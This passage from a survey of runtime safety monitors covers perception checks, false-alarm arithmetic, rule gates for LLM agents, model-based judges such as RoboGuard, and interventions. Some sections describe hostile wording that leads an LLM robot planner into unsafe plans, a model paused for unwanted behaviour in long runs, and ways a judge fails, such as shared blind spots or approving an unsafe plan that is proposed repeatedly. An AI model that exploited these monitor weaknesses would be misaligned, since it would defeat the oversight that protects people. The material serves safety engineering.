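A monitor can use the network's outputs and some knowledge of how physical objects behave to detect likely errors. If a pedestrian is ten metres ahead in one frame and absent from the next, the detector has probably failed. The monitor can check for this kind of flickering, for implausible sizes or for objects whose labels keep changing. These checks don't catch a steady error, such as the detector missing the same pedestrian in every frame.

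A second sensor can reveal some of these steady errors. Zhou and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, checked how a network divided a camera image into roads, vehicles and other regions against the shapes measured by LiDAR. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a second camera to look for objects that the detector had found in only one of two similar images. Perception Simplex, described earlier, also uses LiDAR to find obstacles that the main software misses. These checks work only for errors that affect geometry. For example, LiDAR can confirm that a speed limit sign is present but can't show whether the limit is 30 or 80.

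Engineers can combine methods that detect different errors. Cofer and colleagues fitted a learned aircraft-taxiing system with four monitors that used other sensors, conventional image processing and input reconstruction. The survey reports that the combination kept the aircraft on the runway in every test where the network would have steered it off.

### A second model that predicts failure

Engineers can train a monitor to find signs of failure instead of choosing them in advance. They run the monitored network on many examples, record where it does badly, and train the monitor to recognise similar conditions. Kuhn and colleagues trained one on sequences of camera images and vehicle data from before a self-driving car disengaged, so that it could predict future disengagements.

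Real failures are rare, so researchers often create artificial ones. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) starts with 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs and a classifier that is 98% accurate on them. It applies every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur to the images, which produces 25 versions of the dataset with 102,750 images in total. It then measures the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigns the version to one of three accuracy bands.

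| Classifier's accuracy | Versions of the dataset | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit the top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over to a person |

A second network learned to assign images to these bands and was right 92% of the time. That does not mean it detected 92% of the classifier's errors, because under these thresholds the monitor could correctly report normal operation while the classifier misread almost three signs in ten. Always choosing the first band would have been right for 60% of the images. The 92% may also be too high, because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. They describe the experiment as a simple demonstration and say that more realistic examples are needed.

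The same idea can apply to learned decisions. Many reinforcement learning agents calculate Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action available in the current state. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor to predict safety violations from these values. They reduced the agent's many possible states to a smaller set of abstract ones to make the learning problem manageable. They report that the monitor was accurate, had a low false alarm rate and could predict a violation about halfway through a run.

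An early warning like this is valuable if a safe action is still available. However, the monitor depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent has learned to expect a high reward from a dangerous action, the Q-values may look normal, and the monitor can recognise the danger only if its training runs contained similar cases.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Much research on monitoring neural networks has focused on unfamiliar inputs, partly because they are easy to create for a test. Researchers train a network on one collection of images, add images from another, and count how many of the added images the monitor rejects. But a vehicle is in danger only if the network gives a wrong answer, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always cause one. A network may, for example, read a sign correctly through slight fog. It can also mislabel familiar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues put the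 accuracy of the leading model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at about 91%, which means it mislabels about nine familiar images in a hundred.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) show in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* how much the choice of test matters. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and changed the brightness of the test images to create unfamiliar ones. They compared a monitor that had learned the normal range of activations inside the classifier with one that had learned the normal range inside an auto-encoder unconnected to the classifier.

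The auto-encoder monitor was much better at finding images with altered brightness. The results look different if the monitor's job is to reject the classifier's wrong answers. These percentages follow from the published scores:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the auto-encoder | 57% | 45% |
| Based on the classifier | 23% | 23% |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin and three colleagues tested two simple monitors. The one based on the classifier did no better than rejecting images at random, and the other did only a little better. The paper therefore argues that researchers should judge monitors by the network errors they detect. The team chose simple monitors to illustrate this point, so the results are not evidence against the best detectors. But an earlier comparison by Ferreira and others in 2021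 also found that several published methods performed worse than their original papers had suggested.

Dario and colleagues build on this argument and separate three questions that earlier work often mixed together: whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the network is handling this input correctly. For the runway detector, the designed conditions include clear daylight and an aircraft within three nautical miles of the runway, rolled by no more than 10 degrees. An ordinary rule can check the aircraft's position and attitude.

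Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) came from positions and attitudes inside the specified limits. Training on the rest would have exposed the network to many situations in which it was not supposed to operate, so Dario's team removed them. Their rule-based monitor could not detect fog, which is outside the designed conditions, because the dataset contained no weather information. It would accept a foggy image taken from a permitted position, so detecting fog was left to the monitors that examine the image or the network.

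### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Even a correctly detected error may not matter. If a car mistakes a tree for a street lamp, it will probably drive in the same way, whereas missing a pedestrian can kill someone. Guerin and colleagues therefore propose measuring what the monitor does to the whole system. For each test case, engineers assign one score for safety and another for progress with the mission. If S and M are the averages of these scores, the three measures are:

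- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The first two add up to the hazard that existed before anyone fitted the monitor.

Guerin's team applied the measures to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, they disturbed the camera image with effects such as smoke, glare or missing pixels, and a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if an object suddenly appeared in front of the car. The team scored the monitor both on whether it detected the detector's errors in each frame and on whether it prevented accidents.

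In a similar study, a drone had to make an emergency landing. A network chose possible landing areas, and the monitor examined each one again at a higher resolution. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The study scored the results in two ways, by checking each area separately and by comparing the places where the drone would finally land. Availability did not matter because the mission was already over.

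| Test | What was scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Each landing area | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not used |
| Drone | Final landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not used |

When scored frame by frame, the car's monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. In the simulation as a whole, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell much more in the simulation because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, even though false alarms affected only 6.5% of frames. The car would have lost less availability if it could have resumed driving.

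The drone's monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by landing area but only a third when scored by landing place. False alarms reduced safety as well as availability, because rejecting a good area could leave the drone with a worse one or force it to use the parachute above a road.

These three measures have since come into wider use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a monitor made of learned fuzzy rules. Dario and colleagues use a simplified version that treats each image separately, which makes testing much easier but leaves out the effects over time that changed the result for the simulated car.

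### What a detection rate of 93.5% can mean

A neural network fails silently when it gives a confident wrong answer and the rest of the system receives no error message. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a method for catching these failures called the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write a requirement in signal temporal logic, and a program turns it into a small monitor that watches the network's inputs and outputs. Yang and Wang report a detection rate of 93.5%.

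The test used a pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The only requirement was that any object the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it remained in that area. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of them.

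In one of these runs, low sun dazzled the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm because a person could not have left the area so quickly. In another run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.

The 93.5% comes from only 31 simulated runs, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%. It covers only runs that broke the one requirement the monitor was built to check, so a high rate is to be expected. The figure doesn't include other perception errors. It doesn't include accidents either, because the experiment measured alarms and not what the car did after them.

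In the two misses, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the requirement did not apply, because it covered only objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that the detector must never call a real pedestrian a statue. That rule works in a simulator, which records what each object really is. On the road, the monitor would have to know what the object really is, which is what the detector got wrong. A monitor could check a rule that statues do not walk, although that rule would be less complete.

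There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so the true rate is below 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. Yang and Wang do not give a false-alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, although false alarms seem most likely in bad weather.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can have impressive detection and false alarm rates and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a network makes an error in one frame out of 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of errors and raises a false alarm in 2% of the frames without one. In 100,000 frames:

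- The network makes 100 errors, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- The other 99,900 frames produce 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are real is 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

At a false alarm rate of 2%, fewer than one alarm in twenty is real, because correct frames are much more common than errors. At ten frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or turn off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

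Vardal's team suggests waiting for several high-risk inputs before raising an alarm, since one wrong output in a continuous stream may not affect the vehicle. The table shows what waiting could achieve if errors last five frames and the monitor's result in each frame is independent of the others. The delay is the shortest possible time between the first frame of an error and the alarm.

| Alarm condition | Chance of catching an error | False alarms in 100,000 frames | Shortest delay |
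|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | Over 99.9% | 1,998 | None |
| Three of the last five frames | 99.9% | About 8 | 0.2 s |
| Three frames in a row | 94% | About 1 | 0.2 s |
| Five frames in a row | 77% | Practically none | 0.4 s |

If the 100 wrong frames come in 20 errors of five frames each, waiting for three flagged frames in a row gives about 19 real alarms and one false one. But waiting also delays the alarm. In the earlier example, the car approaching the wall at 11 metres per second had 2.65 metres to spare. A delay of 0.2 seconds would use 2.2 of those metres, and a delay of 0.4 seconds would make the collision unavoidable, so the safety margin has to include the delay.

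False alarms are also not independent from frame to frame, because a shadow that triggers one is usually still there in the next frame. Filtering therefore works much less well against them than against random noise. Suppose that each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The roughly 2,000 false alarms then form about 400 groups, averaging five frames each, and 256 of these groups last at least three frames. Waiting for three alarms in a row would still leave about 13 false alarms for every real one. Waiting longer would remove more false alarms but also miss more real errors.

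### Error rates that depend on the situation

The share of alarms that are real also changes with the network's error rate. If thick fog raises the rate from one frame in 1,000 to one in 20 and the monitor performs as before, 71% of its alarms will be real. An engineer who knows how the error rate varies can therefore choose a different alarm threshold, or a lower speed, for each situation.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate performance in this way. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations such as "clear and daytime" or "foggy and dawn or dusk", and counts the network's successes and failures in each. If the network found r people and missed s, the estimated probability of finding the next one is

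(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2).

The extra terms keep the estimate near one half when there is little evidence. The method also calculates an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Herd's team applied this to an object detector and the validation images from BDD100K, a large set of labelled driving scenes.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
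|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detection rate was 65% overall but only 25% in fog. The fog figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 22 people, but if the detections were independent, that would be enough to make a true rate of 65% very unlikely. Several of the people may have been in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. A manufacturer could reasonably keep the car out of fog at dawn until somebody had collected more data.

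This method estimates how often the detector fails, but it does not catch individual failures as they happen. It also needs correct answers, which can come from shadow mode, where the network runs in a real vehicle without controlling it and people label the recorded images later.

The method also has to identify the situation correctly. If the system is 80% sure that it is foggy and 20% sure that it is clear, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear count. Persistent misidentification can distort the estimates more. If 1% of the clear daytime results went into the category for fog at dawn or dusk, they would outnumber the 22 genuine results there and raise the estimated detection rate from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues tested such errors and concluded that they mainly make the situations harder to tell apart, without producing overconfident estimates. In this example,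 however, the uncertainty given by their formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 even though the estimate had become less accurate.

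## What changes when a foundation model makes the decisions?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, so it can attempt tasks that nobody prepared it for. When one makes an autonomous system's decisions, engineers can no longer list the system's tasks in advance, let alone everything that could go wrong in them.

### How a foundation model controls a machine

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot whose planner is the language model GPT-4o. The planner receives a request and a text map of nearby places and objects. It returns a list of function calls, such as one that sends the robot to a region, and ordinary software carries them out.

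A vision-language-action model, such as the π0.5 policy described earlier, predicts a chunk of upcoming movements, carries out the first few, and then predicts again. A software agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an airline booking.

Systems in which a foundation model makes the decisions are hard to monitor partly because nobody can fully specify what they should do. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), a review of 262 papers, points out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context and extend over time. Nobody can calculate a worst case for what a robot might do with, for example, a mug of water.

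Software agents also act in a world without equations of motion, so the monitor cannot calculate a stopping distance. But it can usually read the exact current state from a database, which it can never do from a camera, and most requests can be delayed while the monitor checks them.

### One request and its hazards

SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for household robots, pairs safe instructions with dangerous ones. One safe instruction is to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a houseplant. In the dangerous version, the robot pours the water onto a laptop, though its arm may move in exactly the same way.

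Suppose the robot has a fixed physical envelope, meaning limits on its speed, force and position that stay the same for every task.

| Hazard | Does the envelope catch it? |
|---|---|
| The arm swings too fast near a person | Yes, from speed and distance |
| The hand presses too hard on the table | Yes, from force |
| The mug tips over on the way | Only with a tilt limit, which would also prevent pouring |
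| The robot pours the water onto a laptop | No, the movement is normal |
| The plant stands beside a power strip | No, unless somebody has marked the area |
| The mug contains bleach | No, the liquid moves like water |

The last three hazards depend on what the objects are. The tilt limit has the same problem as the runway robot's collision rule, because the robot's job requires the dangerous action. A monitor could allow tilting only over the plant, but then it would have to identify the plant.

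### Explicit rules checked before each action

One solution is to write the missing knowledge as rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the rule for the mug, the trigger is any pouring action, the condition is that the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the response is to stop. The list includes the houseplant but not the laptop. It also leaves out anything nobody thought of, so the robot would not water a new kind of plant until someone added it.

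Wang and colleagues tested 12 such rules on 250 dangerous household tasks in ten categories. The agent carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took 1.11 milliseconds on average, compared with 9.82 seconds for a typical run.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. It shows that the language can express these rules and that the software enforces them, but it provides little evidence about hazards that the rule writers had no description of.

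The same paper also reports tests of an agent that writes and runs code. The published counts add up to 422 attempts to run code after risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper gives a flagging rate of over 90%, which seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended bug. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

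Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the household robot, the paper describes 95.56% as both the share of dangerous cases stopped and the precision, which is the share of blocked actions that were really dangerous. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering the houseplant. Another rule did not treat putting a kettle full of wine on a stove as unsafe.

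### Rules that read the database

Explicit rules can be more exact for software agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer-service agent for an airline. The agent's tools would carry out any correctly written request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

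The researchers added four gates, which are short programs that check each request against the database before the request takes effect. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. When a gate blocks a request, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The gates raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain extends almost to zero. The gates still blocked requests in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs, so the stronger model did not make them redundant.

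In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Without the gates, the agent handled this correctly in at most one of 16 runs, and with them it succeeded in all 16. False statements that can mislead the language model don't affect a program that reads the booking record.

The quality of the gates varied enormously. The table compares the requests they blocked with those that the benchmark's reference solutions also avoided.

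| Gate | Requests blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |

All four gates are deterministic, yet the baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time. Determinism makes such an error easy to find and reproduce once someone looks for it. In a second test, with a shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, adding gates didn't help, and one gate had a bug that blocked valid retries.

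Reddy and colleagues also designed the gates to let a request through if the gate crashes. That is reasonable when a false block only delays a customer. For a robot holding a mug over a laptop, it would be safer to block the action.

Some rules concern the order of actions, for example that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces such rules while the language model is generating its answer, much like a preemptive shield. The paper claims full compliance with the rules and no harmful actions across several benchmarks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that most rule systems are more limited because they rely on fixed, handwritten rules and do not model how far the task has progressed.

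### A second model as the judge

A language model can supply context that a fixed list of rules lacks. If someone brings home a record player, a second model can probably infer that water would damage it, even before an engineer updates the rules.

Ravichandran and colleagues built a guard called RoboGuard that uses a language model for this inference and a formal check for the decision. Before the robot starts, its designers write a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone. During operation, the guard's model reads these rules and the current map, and reasons step by step about what they mean in this place. For the household robot, it might produce

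G ¬pour(laptop),

where G again means "always". A program converts such formulas into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed actions through it. A plan that breaks a formula does not reach the robot.

The guard's model never receives the user's request, so wording that misleads the planner does not reach the guard. The researchers tested this with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environments. When the requests were plainly worded, the planner produced unsafe plans in 1.3% of cases without the guard and 0.2% with it. When the requests were worded to defeat the planner's training, the guard reduced unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot completed every safe task in both conditions.

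On the real robot, the rate of unsafe plans under hostile wording fell from 100% to zero. With only 35 harmful requests, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. The experiments are much stronger evidence about hostile users than about honest mistakes. The planner already refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, which left the guard little to improve, and few tests resembled a request from a well-meaning owner for something that happens to be dangerous.

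The formal check is proven correct, so the remaining failures came from the formulas. In some tests, for example, the guard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The map can cause failures too. In one run, the robot's task was to collide with a person, but the guard produced no rule at first because the map contained no people. It added the rule once the robot detected someone.

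Other monitors check the robot's progress instead of its plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is failing at its task. The robot keeps moving while the model processes the video, so if the answer takes three seconds and the hand moves at 0.2 metres per second, the hand travels 60 centimetres in that time. A three-second delay seems short enough to detect that a robot is stuck, but too long to prevent a spill.

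Judges can also review a long sequence of actions that might each look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused a long-running model after it behaved in unwanted ways, then restored limited internal use under a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session.

### Policies that leave no plan to read

A vision-language-action model outputs a stream of movements without named steps, which gives a judge much less to evaluate. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of failure inside the model.

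*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal activations of such models during successful and failed runs. If failures in different tasks produce similar activations, the detector should also work on tasks it was not trained on. In simulation, it scored 78.0 on unseen tasks, against 73.9 for the best other method. This score is the percentage chance that a random failed run receives a higher failure score than a random successful one, so guessing would score 50. The four-point improvement is useful, but the detector would still rank more than one in five such pairs wrongly.

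The detector adds less than a millisecond to each prediction. Several rival methods sample many actions from the policy and measure how much they differ, which is a natural test for a model that chooses its actions by sampling. But generating ten actions instead of one made two of the policies about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, warn that such delays can themselves push a robot into unfamiliar states. Their detector needs only one predicted action chunk at a time and no recordings of failures. It raises an alarm if the model's activations are far from those produced by its training data, or if successive chunks disagree.

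Suppose one chunk places the hand at 30, 31 and 32 centimetres over the next three steps, and the following chunk places it at 30, 27 and 24 centimetres for the same steps. The differences are 0, 4 and 8 centimetres, which average 4. Dividing that average by the 6 centimetres of movement in the new chunk gives a score of 0.67.

A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the detector smooths the score by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one. If the disagreement starts suddenly and continues, the smoothed score takes seven predictions to get halfway to its new level. The check on activations doesn't have this delay, which is one reason to use both.

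The detector's results varied widely across six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of failures found, it scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with one policy and 0.63 on a task with cups with the other.

Both detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm. A robot that pours water onto a laptop as instructed has succeeded, while one that drops an empty plastic mug has failed. SAFE sets its alarm threshold using conformal prediction to limit false alarms in successful runs, so stopping the laptop run would count as a false alarm. Like the anytime-valid monitor described earlier, these detectors need separate limits on what the arm may physically do.

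### A fast physical layer below a slow semantic one

The obvious way to combine these designs is to have a physical layer enforce limits on speed, force and distance many times a second, while a semantic layer interprets objects and instructions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar architecture in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Foundation models help interpret the scene and plan, but do not control the machine directly, and a Simplex layer runs underneath. The paper presents a research agenda rather than an experiment, so it supports the logic of the design more than its performance.

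The semantic layer is too slow to serve as an emergency stop. If it took two seconds to respond while the arm carried the mug at 0.5 metres per second, the arm would travel a metre in that time, which is farther than many arms can reach.

The layers work better together if the slow one sets limits for the fast one. When the semantic layer finds a laptop on the map, it can mark a zone of 30 centimetres around it that an open mug must not enter. The physical layer doesn't need to know what a laptop is. If it reacts in 0.05 seconds and can slow the arm by 2 metres per second each second, the arm needs

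0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 0.09 metres

to stop, so the physical layer must act 39 centimetres from the laptop. The two-second delay no longer affects the margin, provided that the laptop was there when the semantic layer last checked. Brunke and colleagues (2025), whose work Ravichandran's team reviews, also used language models to generate constraints from context.

If somebody puts a laptop beside the plant while the robot is filling the mug, the robot receives the new zone two seconds late. It should therefore wait for a fresh semantic check before any step it cannot undo. Checking only the pour would add two seconds, while checking all five steps of the mug task would add ten and roughly double the length of the average run in Wang and colleagues' household tests. The wait also needs a time limit, because a language model's response time can vary greatly even for the same question.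 If no answer comes within the limit, the robot should keep the mug upright.

The layers are independent only if they use independent information. If the camera software labels the laptop as a tray, the semantic layer creates no zone for the physical layer to enforce. The limits on speed and force still work, since they can rely on sensors in the joints. A perception error can therefore remove the protections that depend on identifying objects while leaving the purely physical ones intact.

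### When the judge shares the planner's errors

The main objection to a model-based judge is that it has the weaknesses of the model it judges. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own system, applies this objection most strongly to a model that checks itself, whose confidence "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". It adds that a second model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. It concludes that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, and leaves the final decision to explicit rules and validated physical calculations. The argument rests on design principles rather than measurements, but even a partial overlap in blind spots makes a judge much less useful.

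Suppose a planner produces an unsafe plan 2% of the time and a judge misses 5% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of all plans are unsafe and get past the judge. Now suppose half of the unsafe plans come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, so it misses all of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of unsafe plans, and 1.05% of all plans are unsafe and get through. The judge roughly halves the risk, while its operators may have expected a twentyfold reduction from its test results.

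Randomness causes a separate problem because a judge that rejects an unsafe plan once may approve it later. If the judge rejects a particular unsafe plan 90% of the time and the agent proposes it ten times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if the judgments are independent. Agents do repeat themselves. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same gate, never found a permitted alternative, and failed the task. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so repeating the request doesn't improve its chance of approval. A model-based monitor could get some of this benefit by storing its rejections.

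RoboGuard's results suggest that the judge's randomness is manageable. In one set of tests with hostile wording, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through, and the rate stayed the same when the guard's model sampled more randomly. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the model also sampled more randomly.

The same experiments are partial evidence against the objection about shared errors. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, yet the guard worked well, probably because it did not receive the wording that had misled the planner. Giving two copies of a model different information can therefore keep them from making some of the same errors, but it cannot help with gaps in what the model learned. If GPT-4o does not associate some ordinary object with a danger, both copies are likely to overlook the danger.

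Using a different model as the judge should reduce these shared gaps. If they accounted for a tenth of the unsafe plans in the example instead of half, the judge would miss 14.5% and about 0.29% would get through. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear power, where identical copies of software fail together and engineers defend against this with diverse designs. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so engineers would have to measure the overlap on actual unsafe plans rather than infer it from who made the models.

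Another option is to use the model only to draft the rules, which engineers then review, test and correct before the robot goes into service. A reviewer would notice that o1's ban on pouring also forbids watering plants. Setting the rules in advance removes the randomness from operation and makes the check almost instantaneous, but the rules cannot respond to the new record player. RoboGuard is a compromise that fixes the general rules but derives new formulas for each scene.

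The judge can also leave the decision to a person when it is uncertain, and conformal prediction can calibrate when it does so. Suppose engineers have 99 examples of dangerous plans and the judge has given each one a danger score. If the robot asks for help whenever a new plan scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these, the chance of missing a new dangerous plan is at most 5%, because (99 + 1) × 0.05 = 5. As before, the new plan must come from the same source as the examples. This is doubtful for an open-ended household robot, and the judge may confidently give a low score to a kind of danger that the examples don't include.

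Abstention also burdens the owner. A robot that makes 200 plans a day and asks about 3% of them will interrupt its owner six times a day. The owner may soon approve everything without looking, so it makes sense to settle as many cases as possible with explicit rules and ask only about the few that depend on judgment.

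## What should a monitor do when it intervenes?

Besides asking a person, a monitor that has found a problem can refuse a command, slow the machine down, send it along a prepared escape route or cut its power. Each of these responses requires some part of the machine to still be working, and designers have to make sure it isn't the part most likely to have failed.

### What each intervention relies on

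The table runs roughly from the mildest intervention to the strongest.

| Intervention | Example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Block a change | Refuse a lane change | The block itself, and the present course must stay safe |
| Limit a command | Cap the speed | The actuators, and the primary controller in every other respect |
| Reduce operation | Keep off freeways in heavy rain | Early detection of the excluded condition |
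| Follow a stored trajectory | Brake onto the shoulder along a path chosen earlier | Steering, brakes and position estimate, in surroundings that have barely changed |
| Soft stop, then hard stop | Brake gently, then cut the power if that fails | Two separate routes to the brakes, grip, and a safe place to stand |
| Hand over to a person | Alert the driver or ask a remote worker | The alert or radio link, and an attentive person with enough time |

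Blocking an action is a mild intervention because the machine otherwise carries on as before, but it is useless when carrying on is dangerous. Locking the KUKA robot's arm works because a folded arm is harmless at any speed the platform can reach. Blocking a lane change, however, achieves little if the car's current lane ends in 80 metres.

A limit on one quantity, such as speed, leaves the primary controller in charge of everything else, so it helps only with hazards that decrease with that quantity. For example, halving a car's speed from 16 to 8 m/s cuts its braking distance from 16 to 4 metres at a deceleration of 8 m/s², but does not reduce the depth of water on a flooded street.

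When engineers have found a weakness but not yet repaired it, the usual response is to reduce operation. Regulators can also require this. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that new rules let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or the locations and weather in which it operates.

A stored trajectory is meant for cases where the planner itself has failed. In *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2018), Svensson, Masson and colleagues had the car choose from precomputed stopping paths, because finding the best path took too long while driving. A car that brakes from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 6.25 seconds and 78 metres to stop. If its perception has also failed, it drives those 78 metres on old information, and its path won't account for anyone who steps onto the shoulder in the meantime.

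A soft stop is easier on the passengers and the traffic behind than a hard stop, which the monitor can keep in reserve. Suppose a monitor brakes a vehicle at 2 m/s² to stop it just short of an obstacle, and can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. As long as the soft stop is working, a hard stop would need only a quarter of the remaining distance. If that fraction grows, the soft stop has failed and the monitor should switch to the hard stop, allowing for its own reaction time. The hard-stop command must also reach the brakes by a separate route, because one computer crash could otherwise disable both stops. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, similarly distinguishes stops that cut the power at once from stops that brake under control first.

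### When stopping is the hazard

Most of these interventions stop the machine, which is usually safe for a warehouse cart but not for a robot arm that has pinned a worker against a table. On many arms, cutting the power locks the joint brakes, so the arm keeps pressing. Moving it away requires power, a working controller and correct information about which direction will free the worker. Releasing the brakes might also free the worker, but a heavy arm could then fall on him. A monitor for such a robot probably needs to be able to both stop the arm and back it slowly a short distance along the path it has just taken.

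An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it. A small drone that cuts its motors at 100 metres hits the ground about 4.5 seconds later at 44 m/s, ignoring air resistance. The monitor has to choose a manoeuvre instead, which needs the same motors, control surfaces and navigation that may have caused the alarm.

The danger of stopping in live traffic is being hit from behind. Suppose a car has stopped in a fast lane just after a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 m/s, first sees it from 100 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 55 metres, she hits the stationary car at 15.5 m/s.

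A whole fleet can stop at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the shutdown among the company's software problems. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. The same article gets details of another Waymo incident wrong, so both figures need confirming.

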